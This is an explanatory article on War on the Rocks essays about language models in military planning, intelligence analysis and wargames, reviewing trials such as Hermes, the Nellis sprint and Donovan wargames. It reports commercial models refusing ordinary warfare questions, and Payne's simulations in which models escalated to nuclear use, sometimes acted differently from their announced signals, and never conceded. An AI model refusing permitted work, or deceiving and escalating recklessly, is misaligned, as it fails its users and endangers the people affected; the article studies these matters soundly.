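# War on the Rocks essays on generative AI and large language models in defense

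## War on the Rocks and its first trial of a language model

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes commentary on defense, national security and foreign policy. Most of its writers have served in the armed forces or in government, or study war for a living. Since April 2023 they have debated what large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do for military planning, staff work, intelligence analysis and wargames (exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict). The debate began with an account of a small trial at a Marine Corps school.

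### The publication

Ryan Evans started War on the Rocks as a podcast in 2013, after several years in Washington think tanks and a stint in Afghanistan with a US Army program that attached social scientists to combat brigades. The website launched on 8 July that year. In *Introducing War on the Rocks*, Evans (2013) promised analysis from a loosely realist point of view and said the contributors stood out for their experience, which included commanding ships, leading patrols and negotiating treaties. The readers have similar backgrounds. Evans told Nieman Lab in 2017 that about 40 percent were current or former military, and that the rest included civilian officials, contractors, academics and graduate students.

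An essay on the site differs from a research paper. War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* set a length of 800 to 2,500 words, require links instead of footnotes and tell writers to end with a recommendation. The editors reject about 95 percent of submissions. They try to find a subject expert to review each piece they take up, and review and editing together can take from a day to a little over a week. Peer review at a scholarly journal usually takes months, and referees expect enough detail on data and methods to check them. In 2017, War on the Rocks and the University of Texas launched such a journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, which the university's page describes as committed to scholarly rigor. On the commentary site, however, the editors decline articles based on survey experiments and do not publish news reporting. When someone who tested software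 on a military staff writes about it there, readers get a participant's argument and usually little of the record of the test.

Since June 2025, War on the Rocks has published much of its writing on military technology in a separate section, Cogs of War, which also covers the industries that supply that technology. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, pays for the section, though Evans (2025), in *Introducing Cogs of War*, wrote that War on the Rocks keeps ultimate editorial control. The funding is still a change for the site, which the Bloomberg columnist Tobin Harshaw praised in 2019, in *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, for carrying no advertising in a field full of contractors. The section's executive editor, Panter (2026), in *Cogs of War Turns One*, acknowledged early worries that it would promote narrow interests but wrote that it had proven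 independent. Its contributors include startup founders and executives of the big arms makers, so the biography under each piece is worth checking. War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War* bans any use of AI in the writing, even to correct grammar.

### How a language model produces text, and how it goes wrong

*In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* (Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, 2024) explains that developers build a large language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes a vast body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, called weights, to improve later predictions. In the second stage, people supply examples of good answers, and the developers train the model further until it answers questions and follows instructions.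 To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete, without looking up any facts.

That is one source of hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells, because spelling follows regular patterns, but a particular person's birthday follows none. If the date appeared rarely or never in the training text, the model can only produce something that looks like a date. The usual tests make this worse because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model that guesses a birthday will be right once in 365 tries, so guessing scores better than declining. On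 one test of factual questions, an older OpenAI model declined to answer only 1 percent of the time and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A newer one declined 52 percent of the time and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers ranks the older model higher, although its more frequent errors would make it much more dangerous for an intelligence officer to use.

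A common remedy for hallucinations is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so that it can base its answer on them. A user can then check the answer against the passages. The search may still miss the right passage, and the model may still misstate what a passage contains. Hallucinations have become less common since 2023, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, current systems still give false information at times.

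A false statement does more harm if nobody catches it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it weakens people's ability to control a system they nominally supervise. Users make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they act on its bad advice. Research has found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. A model that is nearly always right may therefore get the least scrutiny when it is wrong.

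Officers may be less prone to this than other people, though the evidence is thin. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets did so a little over half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the public. Kahn and her co-authors think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have simply needed less advice, since they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. The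 results may not extend to work with language models, because matching a wing shape to a guide takes seconds, while checking a paragraph about another country's naval doctrine can take an hour.

### What a planning staff does

The commander of a large force has a staff that does most of the planning, with sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and other subjects. The staff works in a fixed order, beginning with mission analysis, which establishes what the task is and what limits it. It then prepares several courses of action, or candidate plans, tests them against what the enemy might do, compares them and presents them to the commander, who chooses one. The chosen plan becomes a written order. Throughout, each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgment of its own part of the situation.

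Most of this is reading, summarizing and writing under time pressure, which is why language models seemed suitable. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists their attractions as a faster tempo, more courses of action and a lighter mental load on commander and staff. But planning also involves a good deal of arithmetic. Planners must work out how many ships there are, how far they must sail and how much fuel they will burn.

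### The Hermes trial

On 12 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, War on the Rocks published *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023). Benjamin Jensen was a professor at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Dan Tadross, a Marine reservist, managed the defense and intelligence accounts at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Defense Department. They believed nobody had yet used a language model to help with military planning.

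A volunteer team from Scale AI adapted an existing exercise at the school, in which student teams had to design activities and investments across a whole region that would deter an adversary without going to war. The volunteers named their model Hermes and loaded it with American military doctrine, intelligence from public sources, academic literature on deterrence and the adversary's own doctrine. Jensen and Tadross do not specify what "loading" involved, which is probably the most important missing detail for anyone who wants to repeat the trial. If Hermes retrieved passages from these texts, students could have checked its answers against them. If the team instead trained the model further on the texts, this only changed the probabilities of the words it produced, and students had no retrieved passage to check.

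Faculty and students worked with the programmers beforehand so that Hermes would suit the way planners work and the texts they rely on. The authors' first lesson from this was that officers cannot buy an understanding of their profession and must spend time teaching it to programmers.

Before the exercise, the Scale AI team also taught the students how the model used its reference texts and how to question it. The second lesson, which came from these sessions, was that people must still try to prove an answer wrong and that planners should expect the model to hallucinate. Jensen and Tadross wanted officers to turn their assumptions into hypotheses to test in dialogue with the model, and warned that untrained users would tend to find confirmation of what they already believed. Their two examples of faulty output are a made-up profit figure in a quarterly report for Tesla and computer code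 that rated people as good scientists if they were white and male. Both come from other people's experiments with other models. They give no example of a mistake by Hermes, although the team was watching for them.

During the exercise the team logged the students' questions. Many concerned economics, such as how trade tied the region together and where China was paying for infrastructure under its Belt and Road program. Others were about political calendars, especially elections. Students looked at both the region and individual countries for openings that a deterrence plan could use, and they asked the model to suggest hypotheses about where and when one side might gain an advantage. They also asked about the enemy, with questions such as "What is a joint blockade?" and how a given country employs its diesel submarines.

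Jensen and Tadross call Hermes outstanding on the doctrine questions, which helped the students work out what the adversary might do, but they concede that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting. Doctrine is published text with settled definitions, which is close to the best case for a program that learns from text. Whether a plan is feasible, however, depends on distances and quantities. Yet in the essay's opening scene, a fictional Major Turing uses a language model to check whether fuel supplies can support the offensive her colonel wants, the sort of question that Jensen and Tadross later list as a weakness. Their remark describes the models of early 2023, and leading systems have since reached expert level on tests of graduate science, but nothing in the trial showed that Hermes could have done the fuel calculation.

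In their third and most ambitious lesson, Jensen and Tadross write that a language model, used correctly, can extend "operational art", the military term for the thinking commanders and staffs use to match forces and methods to aims and weigh the risks.

They closed with three proposals for later versions. The first was to add historical case studies, so that a planner facing a blockade could ask how earlier blockades had failed. The second was to teach the models military map symbols, since planners draw as much as they write. An officer would place the symbol for "disrupt" on a map, and the model would identify the tasks it implied. The third was to build a counterpart to Hermes on classified networks, with access to the full set of American war plans. Different headquarters mostly write these plans in isolation and compare them only in a crisis.

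Work on two of these proposals soon followed. In September 2024 a Marine Corps officer told DefenseScoop (2024) that the service was building a language model system around decades of after-action reports from its exercises and operations, which is close to the historical proposal. The classified version came sooner. On 11 May 2023, four weeks after the essay, Scale AI announced in the press release Defence Industries' *Scale Ai Partners With Xviii Airborne Corps For First Llm Deployment* (2023) that it was putting a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The release also introduced Donovan, the company's new product for military and intelligence users.

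### How much the trial can bear

The essay states that Tadross worked for Scale AI and that the company built Hermes. Readers could allow for his interest, but they could not have known that Scale AI was about to sell something very similar to what the third proposal recommends. Jensen taught at the school that hosted the exercise. These ties don't make the account untrue, but they do mean that the only people who judged Hermes had helped arrange the trial, and they offer little evidence that an outsider could check.

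That evidence consists of the log of questions and some informal conversations with students. Jensen and Tadross do not report how many students took part. No group of students planned without Hermes for comparison, and nobody scored the plans or counted the model's wrong answers. The log is decent evidence of what planners want to know when they have such a tool, and the finding that they asked so much about trade and elections is useful to anyone choosing documents for the next version. The log does not show whether the answers were right or the plans improved. Jensen and Tadross's statement that Hermes accelerated planning is an impression, since they had no group working without it to time. The team also kept refining the model during the exercise, with its builders on hand to explain it, and few headquarters could count on that support.

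By November 2024 Scale AI had a military model called Defense Llama, which Tadross traced in part to the company's experiments at the School of Advanced Warfighting and with military commands. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), he explained that commercial models had refused some questions about warfare, even on secure networks. An officer in an exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution, and would "slam the laptop closed". The 2023 essay does not mention refusals. Without a record of failed questions, readers cannot tell whether Hermes never refused or the authors thought its refusals were not worth including.

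Jensen and Tadross call the trial a pilot that was "only illustrative", one sentence after writing that it had demonstrated a need to start integrating language models into military planning. "Only illustrative" is the accurate description. Jensen's claims became narrower with time. In *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023, Jensen complained that people without training in statistics treat a model's output as "either sacred or evil". A year later, in an essay on how people and institutions shape what language models produce, Jensen and colleagues wrote that the models cannot reason strategically and are useful when they have a narrow, clearly defined role in the workflow. This is a much more limited role than an extension of operational art. Marine officers examined the question for longer in the academic year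 2024–25, when a few students at the Command and Staff College used a language model through four planning exercises. Two participants wrote up the lessons for War on the Rocks.

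## Planning and staff work: what trials since 2024 found

### Four exercises at the Command and Staff College

Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer on the faculty, and Sofia Cantu, an Army officer and graduate of the college, describe the trial in *Human-Machine Planning* (2025). A few students had access to the language model in four of the year's five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the vendor's usage data to learn what the students did with it.

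Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. Chapa and Cantu attribute this to mission analysis benefiting from producing many ideas before sorting them, while the later steps narrow those ideas down to a plan. Students who kept using the tool in the later steps rated its answers more highly. Practice may have made them better at questioning the tool, but students who were getting poor answers had probably stopped using it by then, which would raise the average rating even if nobody had improved.

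Students also turned to the model more readily when they worked outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. He expected it to be more reliable on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the advanced parts of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant. Using a language model for unfamiliar subjects is sensible, but it carries a risk that Chapa and Cantu do not discuss. An officer who needs the basics of logistics explained will struggle to notice when the explanation is wrong. The students knew that models hallucinate, but the essay does not report how many false answers they caught.

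Most of the students had little experience with generative AI tools and struggled to get anything useful out of the model, and their enthusiasm soon turned to frustration. When a question came up in a small group, they tended to ask a colleague instead of the model. Chapa and Cantu conclude that a planning team has to change how it works to get value from a model. They recommend that team leaders write prompt templates in advance and require the team to bring in the model's output at fixed checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. A few well-trained members would coach the rest.

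These measures would certainly increase use, but they might not improve the plans. Chapa and Cantu report no comparison of plans made with and without the tool. They judged success by whether students wrestled with it and began to see what it might add. A student who asks the logistician across the table may get a better answer than the model would give, and the logistician can defend it. Until someone scores the plans, low use in small groups could reflect either a fault in the team or sound judgment about the tool.

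### Three roles at U.S. Forces Japan

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes how he and his colleagues used language models to digest guidance, draft text and recast problems while writing a real campaign plan. They worked mostly on classified networks, through the military's Maven Smart System, which gave them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from OpenAI and others.

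The hardest problem was defining the command's purpose. U.S. Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The models produced a series of frameworks that sorted these tasks neatly and came with a plausible narrative, but each failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above another. Since a new version took little effort, the planners could generate several and examine where and why each failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single framework and to accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

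Denzel argues from this that an orderly plan is no longer a reliable sign that somebody has worked through the problem. He credits AI with "raising the floor", because a staff can now produce an adequate plan quickly. But a plan might list alliance exercises, base defense and crisis response as equal lines of effort and read very well without establishing which to cut when aircraft run short. Denzel has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He wants them to give the commander several framings, with an analysis of where each one fails, so that the remaining choices are clear.

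He calls the failure "structural, not technical" and writes that better data, tighter prompts and more iterations cannot fix it, because someone with authority has to set priorities and analysis cannot find them in the data. This holds up well as a claim about authority and accountability. Even if a model ranked a command's objectives perfectly, the ranking would be advice until the commander adopted it, and the commander would still answer for the result.

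Denzel's account does not show that models are unable to rank objectives or that they must produce balanced plans. A planner can ask for a plan that puts one aim first and spells out what the others lose, but Denzel does not report trying this. He observed the tendency toward symmetry in particular models at one headquarters, and a different prompt or a later model might change it. Staffs also wrote evenly balanced plans long before they had AI, as he concedes, though models let them do so with less effort.

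Denzel's own example is open to a similar objection, since accepting three separate roles could itself be a way to avoid ranking them. He answers that the commander can now set priorities within each role, and that no single hierarchy would have described the command truthfully. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which role gets the people or aircraft when two roles need the same ones at once.

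In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at Norway's staff college, worry about an earlier stage, when planners decide what kind of problem they face. Western planners commonly look for an adversary's "center of gravity", the main source of its strength, by breaking that strength down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities. Sookermany and Slensvik argue that AI suits this kind of analysis and will strengthen it at the expense of other traditions. German thinking relied more on a commander's judgment of where to concentrate at a given moment, and Soviet thinking on sustained pressure against the enemy's whole system. In their exercises, student teams that followed the standard template quickly converged on similar plans, while teams that kept questioning the problem reached very different conclusions. They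 do not describe giving either kind of team an AI tool, so the idea that AI will make the convergence worse is a forecast.

### What the Nellis figures compare

The best-known numbers in this debate come from a September 2025 Air Force experiment, which Richards and Arrington (2026) describe in *The Machine Staff*. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, meaning that they could work given constraints such as fuel and the forces available. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action met that standard. Richards and Arrington caution that the vendor had prepared the data beforehand and that the event was a two-week sprint.

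In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that seven teams brought tools, six from industry and one from the Air Force unit that hosted the event. The headline compares the best tool's 97 percent with the 48 percent typical of human performance. The article gives no figure for the other tools.

The organizers also deliberately put the human participants at a disadvantage. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that they took operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both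 sides received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, which the people tended to forget or misremember under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the narrative passages into a form its software could use.

The task was also much smaller than developing what a planning staff calls a course of action. It involved "battle" courses of action, such as how to route an airstrike or where to send aircraft whose base has been damaged. Ohlund described generating them as one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out, and said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

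An earlier sprint that summer shows how much results can depend on the details. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general said that software had produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while operators produced three in 16 minutes. But the software's options weren't necessarily viable, he said, giving the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. Henley was more positive about the same event, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes her finding that the software made errors about as often as people did. In the September sprint, organizers introduced weather by hand, as scripted events such as a closed airfield, so the 97 percent figure is little evidence of whether the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

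The Air Force also has not said whether the best tool was a language model, so anyone who cites the sprint as evidence for language models in planning is assuming that it was. Henley mentions language models only when she discusses the risk of hallucination, which the organizers watched for and did not see. The Air Force has not named the companies. One participant in the series, Raft, says in Defense and Munitions that it paired language models with separate software that acted as the decision engine. Nothing identifies Raft as the maker of the 97 percent tool, but its design shows how a product could use a language model to read a commander's guidance and leave the choice of forces, routes and timing to other software.

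The assumption matters because language models used without such help had done badly at these calculations. In late May 2025 the Army War College used Donovan, the Scale AI product that followed the company's Hermes trial, in a weeklong classified wargame. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that when players asked for movement times, Donovan guessed instead of calculating them. It could not reason reliably about geography, and it lost track of earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory. The faults remained because the program that paid for the licenses could not pay for improvements.

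Unlike Denzel's problem, these failures are technical. A developer can connect a language model to a calculator, a mapping program and a store of past decisions. Wilcox and Pfaff tell buyers that an assistant meant to produce movement tables must be able to do the arithmetic. Some units prefer to leave the task to people for now. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army brigade under Col. Ryan Bell gave each staff section its own bot, built on a language model and military doctrine, and drew lessons from a training rotation in April 2026. The brigade found the bots useful in several ways but did not use AI to develop courses of action because, Bell said, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

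### Smaller headquarters and automated paperwork

Richards and Arrington use the Nellis result to argue for smaller headquarters. Commanders have large staffs because no one person can absorb all the reports on the enemy, friendly forces, terrain and supplies. If software can do much of the work of turning those reports into judgments, a headquarters could manage with fewer people, each more expert. It could then disperse more easily and emit fewer radio signals that an enemy could use to find it. They would shrink the part of the staff that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They would start with the running estimate.

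They acknowledge that a small staff may not have enough people to absorb a shock. Spare people help a headquarters survive when its network goes down or when it loses a section chief in the middle of a crisis. If the model runs on distant servers, the same broken link that isolates the headquarters would also cut off the software that had justified reducing the staff.

The sprint is weak support for this proposal. It tested how quickly tools could generate options from a fixed packet of documents, but a running estimate changes whenever a new report comes in. A software company had also prepared the packet before the Las Vegas sprint began. In a field headquarters, the information staff spends much of its day sorting out inconsistent spreadsheets and half-finished reports, so a commander who cut those posts might have to recreate them under another name.

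Richards and Arrington propose a pilot in which one headquarters would try out alternative staff designs. To be useful, the pilot would also need an ordinary headquarters for comparison and some days when the network fails. Scale AI complains that military experiments produce promising pilots but too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or purchases. The company sells these systems and wants them adopted faster, but its complaint is fair and also applies to its own trial of Hermes.

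Most staff work happens far from any enemy. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes about the officials who prepare papers, charts and briefings in national security agencies, a job Canter has done at the White House, the Pentagon and in the intelligence community. The work has changed remarkably little, in Canter's view, since 1956. It runs through five stages:

1. A requirement arrives. It may be an annual report or a half-formed spoken request.
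2. The agency assigns it to someone.
3. That person analyzes the problem and breaks it into manageable parts.
4. The analysis becomes a deliverable, usually a paper, a course of action or a briefing for a decision.
5. Someone follows the decision through until the work is complete.

Dividing the job this way lets an agency decide which parts to automate, rather than whether to automate the whole job. Automation works best on predictable tasks with good data, but many of an action officer's assignments are ambiguous. An agency that automates too little may be satisfied with its progress while its processes stay outdated. If it automates too much, its staff lose the habit of critical thinking and nobody can tell which person was responsible for a decision.

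Canter's third danger, uneven automation, gets less attention elsewhere. Offices that depend on one another become poorly coordinated when some work much faster than others. A smaller field headquarters could have the same problem if its intelligence estimate changed every few minutes and its logistics estimate once a day, because planners would combine current information about the enemy with yesterday's fuel figures. These warnings are well informed, but Canter bases them on experience and reports no trial.

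### Over-trust and loss of skill

The Army War College has observed over-trust in a wargame. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theater army staffs played a game set in the Pacific, and one team had Donovan, which then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The faculty had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what earlier games had shown, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and that the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one player deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

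This is both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. It also illustrates Denzel's warning about plausible plans, though arithmetic could have exposed the error in this one. A better tool might have caught the shortage, but it would not have made the player less willing to defer, and could have made the player more so if automation bias grows as tools become more reliable.

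Wilcox and Metcalf's other example is less convincing. In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI inherently cannot raise a consideration that its input does not suggest. One omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence for a claim about all such models, and the article does not report that anyone asked Donovan what the strategists had overlooked. The strategists also missed Taiwan, although the argument assumes that people can make such connections. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

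They advise thinking about a problem before giving it to a model, and letting officers see models fail in training before they rely on them in planning. Chapa and Cantu want a checkpoint for the model in initial mission analysis, when a team is most open to anchoring. They ask team members to compare their own analysis with the model's, which is compatible with the advice to think first if members write theirs before seeing the model's. Denzel's practice of generating several framings might also help, since a team that sees three different answers has less reason to cling to one. None of these trials tested either idea.

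There is even less evidence on the loss of skill, since a game that lasts a day or a week cannot show whether skills fade over years. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that officers who routinely let a model think for them will lose the judgment that a career is supposed to build, and they advise a staff to stop using the software whenever the staff no longer understands its own plan. This warning applies directly to the smaller staff that Richards and Arrington envision, because it needs more expertise from each officer. Officers acquire some of that expertise through years of work on running estimates, which Richards and Arrington would automate first. Wilcox and Pfaff cite Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable to make a related point, that if people benefit from doing the planning, a headquarters that takes them out of it loses part of that benefit, however good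 the plan.

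## Intelligence analysis and wargaming

### Too much to read, and fixed ideas about it

Military planners rely partly on intelligence analysts to judge what the enemy will do. Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, describes American agencies that collect more than their analysts can examine. Cooper, a career Army intelligence officer, thinks language models can summarize long documents, translate foreign ones and find links an analyst might miss between intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images.

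But more reading does not help analysts who have already decided what the evidence means. Cooper's example is Israel before the 1973 war. After Israel's victory in 1967, its intelligence service worked from a set of assumptions it called "the conception". The service believed that Egypt and Syria would attack only together, and only once they had missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields and cities, as well as Soviet air defenses to counter Israel's air force. Analysts fitted incoming reports to these assumptions, and the joint attack took Israel by surprise. Cooper concludes that intelligence failures usually come from faulty analysis rather than too little collection. Summary and translation mostly help analysts handle volume, so asking a model to look for flaws and inconsistencies in an assessment is the use on his list most relevant to 1973.

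A model could also reinforce fixed ideas. If an agency trains one on its past assessments, the model learns the assumptions in them along with the facts and repeats those assumptions in its drafts. If analysts then publish the drafts and the agency uses them to train the next model, the number of reports supporting the assumptions grows, although nobody has collected any new evidence for them.

Cooper wants agencies to clean their training data so that it represents sound, validated methods, but unsound methods are hard to identify in time. In 1972 the conception was the accepted view, and a reviewer selecting sound Israeli assessments would probably have kept the ones built on it. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, write that US assessments before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and intervened in Syria in 2015 "overweighted past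 precedent" and discounted what Russian leaders had said in public. A model trained on those assessments would have learned to discount the same statements. In the fall of 2021 analysts did foresee the invasion of Ukraine, but only after they obtained specific intelligence about Moscow's plans, which no archive of old assessments could have given them.

An agency can create the same loop without training a model if it uses retrieval-augmented generation and includes its own past assessments among the documents. To test for this, it could ask a model the same question several times with only the new reports and several times with the old assessments added. If adding the old assessments moves the answers toward the agency's established view, they are responsible for the shift. Cooper reports no such test, so the warning is plausible but unproven.

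### The cost of checking

Because models hallucinate, Cooper concedes, analysts will have to spend time verifying their output, which "calls into question the utility of this technology". In a hypothetical case, an analyst needs 240 minutes to write a report, while a model drafts it in 10 but leaves 40 claims to check. If each claim takes 5 minutes, the checking takes 200 minutes and the analyst saves 30 overall, but at 6 minutes a claim the analyst loses 10. Checking only half the claims, at 5 minutes each, would save 130 minutes, so a busy office has a strong reason to skip some of the checks.

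A more accurate model doesn't by itself reduce the checking time. Even if only one of the 40 claims is false, the analyst has to check all 40 to find it, unless something marks the doubtful ones. A faster way to check would help more. Cooper overstates retrieval-augmented generation by describing it as a feature that fact-checks sources, since somebody still has to compare the retrieved passages with the claims. But having the right passage beside each claim could cut the time per claim from 5 minutes to 1. It would not reveal what the draft left out. An analyst has to go back to the original documents to find omissions, and then the summary has saved very little time.

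Cooper expects the time spent now to prove worthwhile as agencies experiment and the technology matures, but gives no measurements. Agencies are already using the technology. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about it. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker". Open sources are a sensible place to begin because the material is plentiful and unclassified, and analysts can often look up the original.

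Checking claims also happens too late to catch a model's influence on how the analyst framed the question. An analyst who asks a model which explanations to consider may get the most common ones, stated with confidence, and then verify every sentence of a report that omits the right one. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think before asking a model. Analysts could do the same, and could also ask several models. Junior analysts who take such questions to a model also have fewer of the conversations with senior colleagues through which analysts learn much of their job.

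Writers in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, stress opposite dangers. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that digital systems that reward speed and readability gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that American intelligence could become obsolete if it does not change. Edmondson's danger is harder to measure, because an agency would have to record which judgments a model contributed to, and how, and then compare those judgments with events over several years. Late reports are much easier to count, so an agency that manages by what it can count will probably favor speed.

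### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A model can be one of the players in a wargame. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, giving one more and better nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew about.

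Each turn followed the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and moved territory toward the side that had escalated further.

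The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. They were given a description of each action but not its numerical value. A nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

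At least one side engaged in nuclear signaling, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The exception to tactical use was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, in which neither side went beyond signaling. The models differed a good deal:

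| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two accidents) |

The 95 percent figure for tactical use may be too high, because Payne's category includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of those actions are threats against the enemy's cities or homeland. Payne counts three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Other percentages are rough too. For example, after one side reached the tactical level or above, the opponent backed down 18 percent of the time according to the main text but 14 percent according to an appendix.

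The rules also penalized restraint, since the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went. The scenario texts discouraged restraint too. In one, players read that backing down would set off a cascade of defections by allies, and in another that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that the models took the scenario's warnings as true. People might also have refused to concede, but the game had no human players for comparison.

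Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate the result, but it doesn't show how much of the escalation they had in common came from the rules.

The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so higher stakes may explain part of the change. Even so, anyone who had tested the model only without a deadline would have wrongly concluded that it was cautious. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.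 Newer versions have since replaced these models, as Payne expected.

### What a game between models measures

Panda and Reddie (2026) replied to Payne in War on the Rocks that April with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie runs wargames at Berkeley. They call Payne's work thoughtful and object mainly to what commentators made of it, but they misreport it in two places. They write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, but the preprint gives that figure for games in which both sides did. Their figures for tactical use and strategic threats match the preprint's. They also credit Payne with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, makes models eager to escalate. Payne suggests nearly the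 reverse, that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained and that the deadline overcame the restraint.

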